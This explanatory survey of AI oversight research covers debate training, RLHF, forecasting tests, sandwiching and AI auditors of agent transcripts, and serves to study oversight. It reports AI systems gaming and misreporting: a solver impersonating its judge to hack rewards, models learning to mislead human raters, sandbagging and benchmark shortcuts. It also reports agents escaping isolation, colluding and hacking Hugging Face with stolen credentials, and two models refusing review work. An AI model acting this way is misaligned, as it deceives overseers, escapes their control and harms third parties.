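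Training can also make a protocol work better than tests with fixed models suggest, because debaters may learn to find each other's mistakes. The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters who have finished learning, so Kenton and colleagues described their 2024 results as a stand-in for a test in training.

Elasky and colleagues came closer by treating the judge's verdicts as labels that a developer could use as rewards. On the logic puzzles, debate improved these labels by 14.0 points with Google's Gemini models and by 15.7 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models. In one of the pairs where debate didn't help, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had checked the answer itself in 82% of those from consultancy but only 31% of those from debate. They didn't train any model on the labels, and they warn that better labels don't guarantee a better model.

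### Training on weak human judgement

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training against a flawed reward makes models better at fooling people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings and then trains another model to score well with it. Wen's team trained a small model this way to answer questions about the QuALITY stories, using one reward model trained on general chatbot preferences and another trained on human judgements of arguments about these stories. They also trained a programming model and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

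The researchers then hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, using 250 questions for each task. The freelancers had three minutes and could read the story. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training (%) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after (%) |
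|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Stories, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

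However, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports serious problems with the story experiments. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly and can only learn to make its answers sound convincing.

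The reviewers repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the shortened stories don't fully explain the original result. The reviewers didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, though they found that roughly a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Wen's team told them it had intended the limited information as part of a realistic setup.

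The human results still show that training against a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may make wrong answers more convincing to people. It is unclear whether ordinary training has this effect, or how large the effect would be.

### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) made debate part of the training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model supplies the reward. Reward hacking means getting more reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The researchers trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that but soon surpassed it.

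In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In debate, a critic wrote a short objection before the judge voted, and its reward was the share of votes the solver didn't get. The solver and critic were the same model with different instructions, and the model was trained on both roles. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in a separate run that rewarded correct answers directly.

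The baseline's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and was doing so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the 72.6% baseline and direct reward, calculated as (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6). This version of the "performance gap recovered" metric measures from the baseline instead of the overseer's own score.

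A gain of two points is small. The lasting accuracy matters more because, on a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop. The baseline also closely resembles the trained open consultancy that Roger expected to be hard to beat.

The comparison favours debate in one way. To keep training stable, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. At any given step, the debate model had therefore learned less, including about how to fool the judge. Slower learning could explain some of the stability, though it doesn't readily explain the higher peak. Running the baseline for longer at the lower learning rate would help show how much of the stability comes from slower learning.

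### What changed under training

Extra rounds of debate made little or no difference to judges in the fixed-model tests by Pallavi Sudhir, Kenton and Elasky and their colleagues, but sometimes made a difference in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate when they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The extra round brought no benefit with the normal judge.

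Training also overrode the models' instructions. The researchers told some critics to act as honest brokers and confirm correct solutions. These critics often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned no reward. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to give right ones. Fixed-model tests, which depend on such instructions, may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models would behave after training for reward.

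The critic can hack the judge as well. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. They think debate training without such restrictions would probably lead to fooling the judge. But a short limit stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When the judge was weak, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

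### Comparisons still missing

Of these studies, only Wen and colleagues' used human judges, and it didn't test an oversight protocol. A useful next experiment would have people judge solutions from two models, one trained with a critic and one without, under time limits like those in Wen's study. If people approved fewer wrong solutions from the model trained with a critic, the critic's benefit would extend beyond the judge model used in training.

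There is even less evidence on training with protocols other than debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried two simple alternatives. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. None of these studies tested market making or iterated amplification. In market making, one model predicts the judge's final belief while another tries to change the judge's mind. In iterated amplification, a person uses copies of a model to answer parts of a hard question, and the model then learns to reproduce the combined answer.

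Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the debate training exactly, because Google DeepMind's problems and training algorithm are proprietary. Even experiments with small open models take a lot of computing power. Each run in the re-examination of Wen's work took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. That demand was one reason the reviewers never tested whether the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning had made the difference in the runs where the stories were still cut short.

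## Forecasts and other questions answered later

Hard question sets become too easy as models improve, and their answer keys can leak or be wrong. Questions about the future avoid some of these problems. For example, a model can't have memorised whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month, and an overseer can't look it up. Once the bank decides, the answer is known without help from experts. The model may still know more of the relevant facts than the overseer, or reason better about them.

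Forecasts are useful for testing oversight when a model outperforms every expert. Sandwiching normally requires someone who can check the model's work, but anyone can check a forecast once the event has happened.

### A forecasting test step by step

Researchers first write questions with a deadline and a clear rule for what counts as a yes. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions and settle them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were clear and checkable, and that the agents settled about 95% correctly. Someone still has to record how events turned out, and this answer key was no more accurate than one written by careful experts.

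The overseer first gives a probability without help. The model then gives its own probability and argues for it, or two models argue for yes and no. The overseer asks questions and gives a final probability. When the deadline passes, the researchers record what happened and score the overseer's first and final forecasts and the model's forecast. The model's score is the deference baseline, so oversight has improved on the model only if the overseer's final forecasts score better than the model's.

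The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the overseer starts at 0.4, the model says 0.6, and the overseer ends at 0.7.

| | Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
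| Overseer alone | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Model | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Overseer after hearing the model | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Overseers get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. An overseer who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they report 70%, compared with 0.30 if they report 100% and 0.25 if they report 50%.

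Scoring by outcomes can also expose arguments that are true but misleading. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) describe an event that seems to have a 10% chance. One fact raises that estimate to 40%, but a second lowers it to 20%. A model rewarded for how much the overseer seems to have learned at the time gets more reward by leaving out the second fact. But the event happens in only 20% of such cases, so overseers who heard both facts would average a Brier score of 0.16, those who heard neither would average 0.17, and those who heard only the first would average 0.20. Lower scores are better, so overseers who heard only the first fact would forecast worse than those who heard nothing.

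Average Brier scores can hide failures on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special insight into the others averages 0.125. A second forecaster, with no special insight into the rare events, improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions and averages about 0.10, a lower and therefore better score. If the rare events are disasters, the first forecaster may be far more valuable.

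### People forecasting with a model's help

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues ran much of this procedure in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). In November 2023, they asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six numbers that would be known about five weeks later, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean in December. One group had GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Another group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that didn't give forecasts.

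Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the good adviser and 28% lower with the bad one, and the difference between the two was not significant. This is surprising, because when the researchers asked both advisers directly for forecasts, the bad one was further from the truth on all six questions. It overestimated the Mediterranean crossings by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

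A question about Bitcoin's computing power explains much of the result. Many people's forecasts were far too low, and some people may have confused the figure with Bitcoin's price. The bad adviser's inflated numbers happened to move its users' forecasts toward the correct answer. Without this question, the good adviser reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%, though the researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

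People may have resisted some of the worst advice, because users of the bad adviser did about as well as the control group on the Mediterranean question. But the researchers trimmed extreme errors before comparing the groups, which would hide some of the damage if a few people had accepted an absurd forecast. They also didn't test whether people improved on the advisers' own forecasts. The study therefore shows that a strong chatbot was more useful than a weak one, but not that people could oversee it or that either chatbot was better than none.

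*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compares forecasts from 14 teams with a language model, 12 teams without one, and the models alone, which forecast every question. The 78 participants worked in teams of three. The researchers sorted the assisted participants into those who mostly adopted the model's answer, those who used it to check a guess of their own, and those who reasoned back and forth with it. But participants chose how to use the model, so any difference in accuracy between these groups may come from differences between the people in them.

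### How good the models are now

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions that are still open when the forecasters answer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

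The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares machines that keep improving with people measured only once. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for fall 2026.

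Forecasters on the main leaderboard could also see a recent market price for each market question, so copying this price is a kind of deference baseline. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and that none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better, the institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

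The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

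The best models and the best people are therefore about even on ordinary forecasting questions. Expert performance is no longer a reliable upper limit, but researchers can still test whether less skilled people use a model well, because the forecasts can be scored against what happened without relying on experts.

### Waiting, luck and shared causes

Questions that resolve in a few weeks give fast feedback, but many of the decisions people most want help with depend on questions that take longer. If a question takes two years to resolve, developers will probably have replaced the model before anyone knows whether its overseers judged it well.

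A single outcome is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% will have an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 50% will score 0.25, but the better forecaster will do worse on about 30% of the questions. By the standard formula, researchers need about 165 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the weaker forecaster says 60% instead, researchers need about 660 questions.

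The answers to real forecasting questions are seldom independent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 American policy in September 2024, when many answers depended on who would win the presidential election. A model that assumed one candidate would win could top the ranking if it guessed right, ahead of a model that gave sensible probabilities. An overseer who trusted a model's one big assumption could also score well by luck. Adding questions about the same year won't fix this, so researchers need several periods with different starting dates.

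Forecasts of AI progress show both problems. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance in summer 2026 of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics) that year, but AI solved one. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A shared mistake about the speed of progress would affect many questions at once.

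### When the past stands in for the future

Researchers can avoid the wait with a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events using only information from before they occurred. But later information can leak in, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this happens.

- **The question gives away the answer.** In 2021, it made sense to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question could not otherwise have an answer yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another set were trivial for a similar reason.
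- **Search engines reveal later events.** A page's listed date may be older than its contents. Even genuinely old pages can give hints, because the search engine ranks them using what it has learned since. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's virology institute.
- **The model knows more than its developer says.** GPT-4o's official training cutoff was October 2023, and it normally denied knowing of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When its instructions said the cutoff was November, it gave the exact date. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting.

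A model can also find and copy human forecasters' predictions. Although these don't reveal the outcome, copying them makes it circular to claim that the model forecasts as well as those forecasters.

Leakage would make an oversight method look better than it is. If the outcome has leaked to the model, its forecasts will be unusually accurate, and overseers who trust it will seem to have judged well. Human overseers make backtests even harder, because they may remember the event.

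Designers can restrict what a model sees. *FutureSim* (2026) replays the first months of 2026 with 330 questions, releasing news articles by date and blocking web search. All the events took place after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs. Such tests are good for trying out a protocol with model overseers, but a final test should use events that haven't happened yet.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome

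Some mistakes are visible immediately. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to an event and 0.4 to its opposite, at least one must be wrong, because they should add up to 1. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such contradictions to find errors in models that people can't otherwise judge. Another example would be giving a team a higher chance of winning the World Cup than of surviving the group stage.

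Researchers looked for contradictions in the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program much stronger than any human. If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, the same side should win after the board is rotated or mirrored. Yet in about 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. A beginner can see that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong without knowing which, or what the best move is. Participants in the 2022 sandwiching trial looked for contradictions in much the same way.

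*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) checked forecasts against ten rules of probability and measured each violation by how much a gambler could be sure of winning from it. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it happens and 40 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.10 and always returns $1. The paper's formula adjusts for how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, and gives this pair a score of about 0.011, just over the 0.01 threshold for failing a check.

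More consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores once the events had happened. For some rules, including one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. But adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions didn't make them more accurate. Consistency was a sign of good forecasting in these models but didn't cause it, and if a developer trained a model to be consistent, its consistency might no longer indicate that it forecasts well.

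Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. A model that gives 0.9 to an event and 0.1 to its opposite passes the simplest check even if the event almost never happens. A deceptive model could also give false forecasts that are consistent with each other. The checks are therefore most useful for showing an overseer where to distrust a model. The 2024 study also includes 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. Their results will show whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over longer periods.

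### Unsolved research questions

Proofs and experiments can also supply answers later. *UQ* (2025) has models answer questions nobody has solved and other models judge the answers without an answer key. It instructs the judges to attempt at least a partial solution before assessing an answer, and to reject answers that are incomplete or merely call the problem open. An oversight experiment could record people's verdicts on the same answers and score those verdicts when someone settles the question. In mathematics, a proof checker might settle it within days.

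However, the questions that get settled first are probably easier or more fashionable than the rest, so an overseer's accuracy on them may not predict accuracy on those that stay open.

Replications are more predictable because researchers can decide in advance which findings to test again. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) studies how people and AI can jointly estimate whether a published result will replicate. An overseer could hear a model's case for or against a finding before the replication takes place. The answer would still be noisy, since a replication of a real effect can fail by chance.

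### Questions that outcomes can't settle

Many decisions depend on what would happen under each of several options, but only one will be tried. A model might predict that a policy will halve crime if a city adopts it. If the overseer is unconvinced and the city does nothing, the forecast can't be scored. If the city adopts the policy and crime falls, it might have fallen anyway. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing models on the strategy game Freeciv for this reason. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times.

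Outcomes also don't show whether the model's argument was sound, since a false explanation can support the right probability. Some oversight questions have no outcome to check against, such as whether an essay is fair or whether a plan fits what its users want. These are close to the fuzzy tasks for which Cotra proposed sandwiching, and people still have to decide what counts as a good answer to them.

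## Open-ended, long and agentic tasks

On a multiple-choice question, the overseer knows that one of the listed answers is right, and can guess even without knowing anything about the subject. A user who asks an AI agent (a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or code editor) to build a website or analyse a dataset gets a single piece of work, with no alternatives to compare it with. Parts of it may be right and others wrong, and the worst fault may be something the agent left out. Its quality also depends on what the user wanted.

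Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than users can review them. Users who must approve one action after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Long reliance on automation may also erode the skills that supervision requires. This is a position paper that draws heavily on older research into automation. But if it is right, a two-hour experiment will overstate how well people oversee agents they use every day.

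Open-ended work therefore needs a substitute for each part of the usual design, and each substitute has its own weakness.

| | Multiple-choice test | Open-ended task | Weakness of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Answer key | A rubric (a list of requirements to check) or expert review | Rubrics can omit what matters, and experts disagree |
| Score | Right or wrong | Partial credit | The result depends on how much each part counts |
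| Reading | Everything | A sample | Rare faults escape |

It is easy to underestimate how often a random sample misses rare faults. If 1% of an agent's files contain a serious fault, a random sample of 100 files has a 37% chance of including none of the faulty ones.

### Breaking a request into small choices

The website study by Zhou and colleagues is the fullest attempt at sandwiching on this kind of task. The model writes a product requirements document, which describes what a site should do before anyone builds it. Zhou's team scored the document instead of the site because judging a large codebase takes expertise, and coding mistakes would be hard to tell apart from misunderstandings of the request.

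The user starts with a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. The model draws up a decision tree with five main branches: the overview, core functions, general requirements such as speed, business rules and user experience. At the end of each branch it asks the user to select or rank a few options, or to reply "don't care" or "don't know". The model summarises the reply, adds it to a running record of preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit. After the user has gone through the whole tree, a model writes the document from that record.

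The researchers created an answer key by working backwards from real websites. For each site, a language model wrote a requirements document and broke it down into individual requirements. The researchers treated this document as what the user secretly wanted. The score is the share of its requirements that the new document satisfies. DeepSeek-R1 played the user and could see the hidden document. GPT-5 and Claude were unsuitable for this role because they would not respond as a user who didn't know or didn't care about something. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did the scoring.

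The table shows the percentage of requirements met in 37 test cases. In the "no interaction" condition, a coding agent wrote the document straight from the short request.

| Model writing the document | No interaction | Free conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is Gemini's relative improvement over free conversation, where Gemini had done worse than with no interaction. Compared with no interaction, the closest equivalent to the deference baseline, the gain is 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. The overall scores also fit poorly with the paper's scores for the five branches. If the branches counted equally, Gemini's gain over free conversation would fall from 54% to 31%, and GPT-5's from 33% to 18%.

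One published example shows how much partial credit matters. A user wanted a tool to monitor how fast a website loads, and one part of the resulting document earned 5.5 points out of 9, or 61%. Three of the requirements received half a point. The score would have been 44% if those three had earned nothing and 78% if they had earned full points. The document lost two points for leaving out a programming interface and a command-line tool, which the real site offered. A non-expert might not want either of them, so the rubric partly measures resemblance to that site.

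Zhou and colleagues checked the models they used in place of people, with uneven results. On 272 questions, the simulated user chose the same answer as human annotators 67.7% of the time, not far below the 72.2% agreement among the annotators. Three candidate judge models agreed closely with one another, and people found only 0.5% of the rubric's requirements unreasonable. But neither result shows that the judge would agree with an expert or that the rubrics were complete. In the test with a real user, which involved one person and ten cases, scores rose as that person answered more questions.

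The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, penalizing it whenever the simulated user replied "don't care". This raised the average score from 52.7% to 53.6%, or to 55.9% when an evaluator that knew the hidden document added its own rewards. Zhou and colleagues conclude that feedback from non-experts is enough to improve the system, but a gain of less than one point is weak support for that. They also warn that an early misunderstanding may shape every later question. Dividing up a task can also lose the task's purpose, as when the model in Xu and colleagues' study turned a suspicious conversation into questions about gardening.

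### Planting known errors

Researchers can also get an answer key for open-ended work by adding errors to it themselves. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this at OpenAI with programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into each program and described it as if they had found it during a review. They were also supposed to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

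Raters then compared critiques of the altered program. They judged whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs. With ordinary programs, raters might have struggled to verify obscure claims, failed to notice what a critique had missed, or been swayed by a polished style. Raters agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug.

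The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, on these ratings. It caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone.

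On programs with mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Neither these natural bugs nor the planted ones are ideal for a test. The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe, but a model might never make them. The natural ones were collected because a person had already noticed them, so they exclude mistakes that people overlook.

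OpenAI later concluded that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a successor that can read a project's entire code and run it. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. If a comment is correct with probability *p*, its expected value is

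*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth making if *p*, the probability that it is correct, is above about 21%. If a correct comment saves only five minutes, it is never worth making.

This reviewer is in everyday use, so OpenAI can measure how often programmers act on its comments. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. This measure needs no answer key, but a programmer may make a pointless change or ignore a real bug, and it doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed. To study missed bugs, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on problems that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed. They acknowledge that this test can't show whether any new problems the reviewer reports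 are real.

### What expertise adds

Sandwiching assumes that experts can tell good work from bad. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent on a data-science task from a real hiring process. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the dataset didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for that information.

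Without intervention, the agent builds the stand-in from the same data it then uses to make predictions. The model appears more than 90% accurate, but the result is circular and means almost nothing. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it. They were four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices.

Experts did understand their work better. When the researchers questioned participants afterwards, the eight experts scored 51% on average, compared with 22% for the ten novices who had got far enough to be scored. But three experts scored zero, and the experts with low scores had mostly left the work to the agent. Participants with high scores submitted work that was only 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the others. Measuring only how much people finished would therefore have favoured those who understood less. Participants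 who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

Participants then reviewed a plan and a finished analysis without AI, both containing planted defects. More than half of them caught most of the defects that were visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with the evidence for it. For example, no one objected when the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean.

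The grading shows a risk in using models to score rubrics. Each participant's work received zero, one or two points on each of eight items. A language model proposed the scores, and two researchers with data-science expertise divided the items between them and checked every score. They corrected only 15 of the 160 scores, but most of the corrections were on the item about circular models, which had only 20 scores. The language model was therefore wrong on at least eight of those 20, on the same kind of mistake that the participants had missed.

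Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Their study had only 20 participants, all from one company, who rated their own expertise and worked on a single task. The time limit may also have penalised careful people who would have finished with another hour.

### An investigation with no answer key

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is an example of oversight when nobody knows the right answer in advance. One of the report's three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, who had proposed sandwiching five years earlier.

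The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000, and tried to check samples of the results.

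Checking was difficult because short extracts made little sense without their context, and the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators didn't notice the missing data for some time, and they expect that other errors remain.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first analysis didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, partly because the attacking agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board the attacking agents were using to coordinate.

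GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. They saw no specific case of this, but weren't confident they would have recognised one.

Some questions were much easier to check, such as whether the transcripts were nearly complete. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can support a claim about most of the activity, but it can't rule out something worse in the transcripts nobody read.

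METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But people couldn't have done a similar investigation in six days without AI, so the realistic alternative was to leave nearly all the transcripts unread.

### Testing the auditors

Researchers can test how reliable such analysis is by using transcripts that people have already labelled. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used METR transcripts in which human reviewers had marked misbehaviour. This included reward hacking, here meaning cheating on a test, and sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. When the auditors were allowed to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

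The sandbagging cases mostly came from models that had been told to underperform, so auditors might do better or worse on spontaneous cases. Two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson didn't try a different prompt to get around the refusals, because they wanted to keep their test comparable with METR's earlier one.

They conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. On their sandbagging figures, if 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, the auditor finds 80 of them, misses 20 and wrongly flags 495 others. People would have to read 575 transcripts to confirm the 80, and would still not know which of the rest were the 20 it missed.

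Estimating a rate is easier, but only when the misbehaviour is fairly common. In this example the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, and the earlier formula for imperfect checkers turns this into the true rate of 1%. But if the auditor's false-positive rate were 4% and the correction still assumed 5%, the estimate would fall below zero. If 20% of the transcripts contained sandbagging, the same error would only lower the estimate to about 19%. For rare behaviour, people therefore have to read a random sample of innocent transcripts to measure the false-positive rate precisely.

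People can also make better use of an automated auditor's scores than the auditor does. In an Anthropic experiment, an automated auditor identified only one of three models built to commit sabotage. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

### When the test itself is faulty

In experiments on agents, a program or a model usually scores the result, and a passing score may not reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of agents' work from 15 benchmarks. They counted a score as misleading only if the test left a shortcut open, the shortcut affected the result, and the agent received credit for it.

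A language model made these judgements. On 53 records from Frontier Science, whose questions are based on published papers, it identified 29 of the 38 cases where people had found that the agent copied its answer from the source. It also wrongly flagged two of the 12 agents that had worked out the answer for copying it.

The audit found misleading scores in 67.0% of Frontier Science records and 66.7% of AutoLab records, but in none from five other test sets. Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the 431 cases. The researchers audited only runs that had passed, and those 331 cases are 34% of all 960 runs. For five test sets other than Frontier Science, they chose records that already looked suspicious, so those rates are probably too high.

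In five cases, Shao and colleagues could compare the score with one obtained without the shortcut. The shortcut inflated each score by between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, the scoring program gave full marks to an empty submission.

Like errors in an answer key, these faults can make good oversight look bad. If the scoring program accepts a copied derivation where the task asked for an original one, an overseer who objects appears to have rejected good work. The agent also seems more capable than it is, so the gap between it and the overseer looks wider. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping full records of agents' work and auditing a benchmark again whenever the agents change, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

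## Overfitting to the test setup

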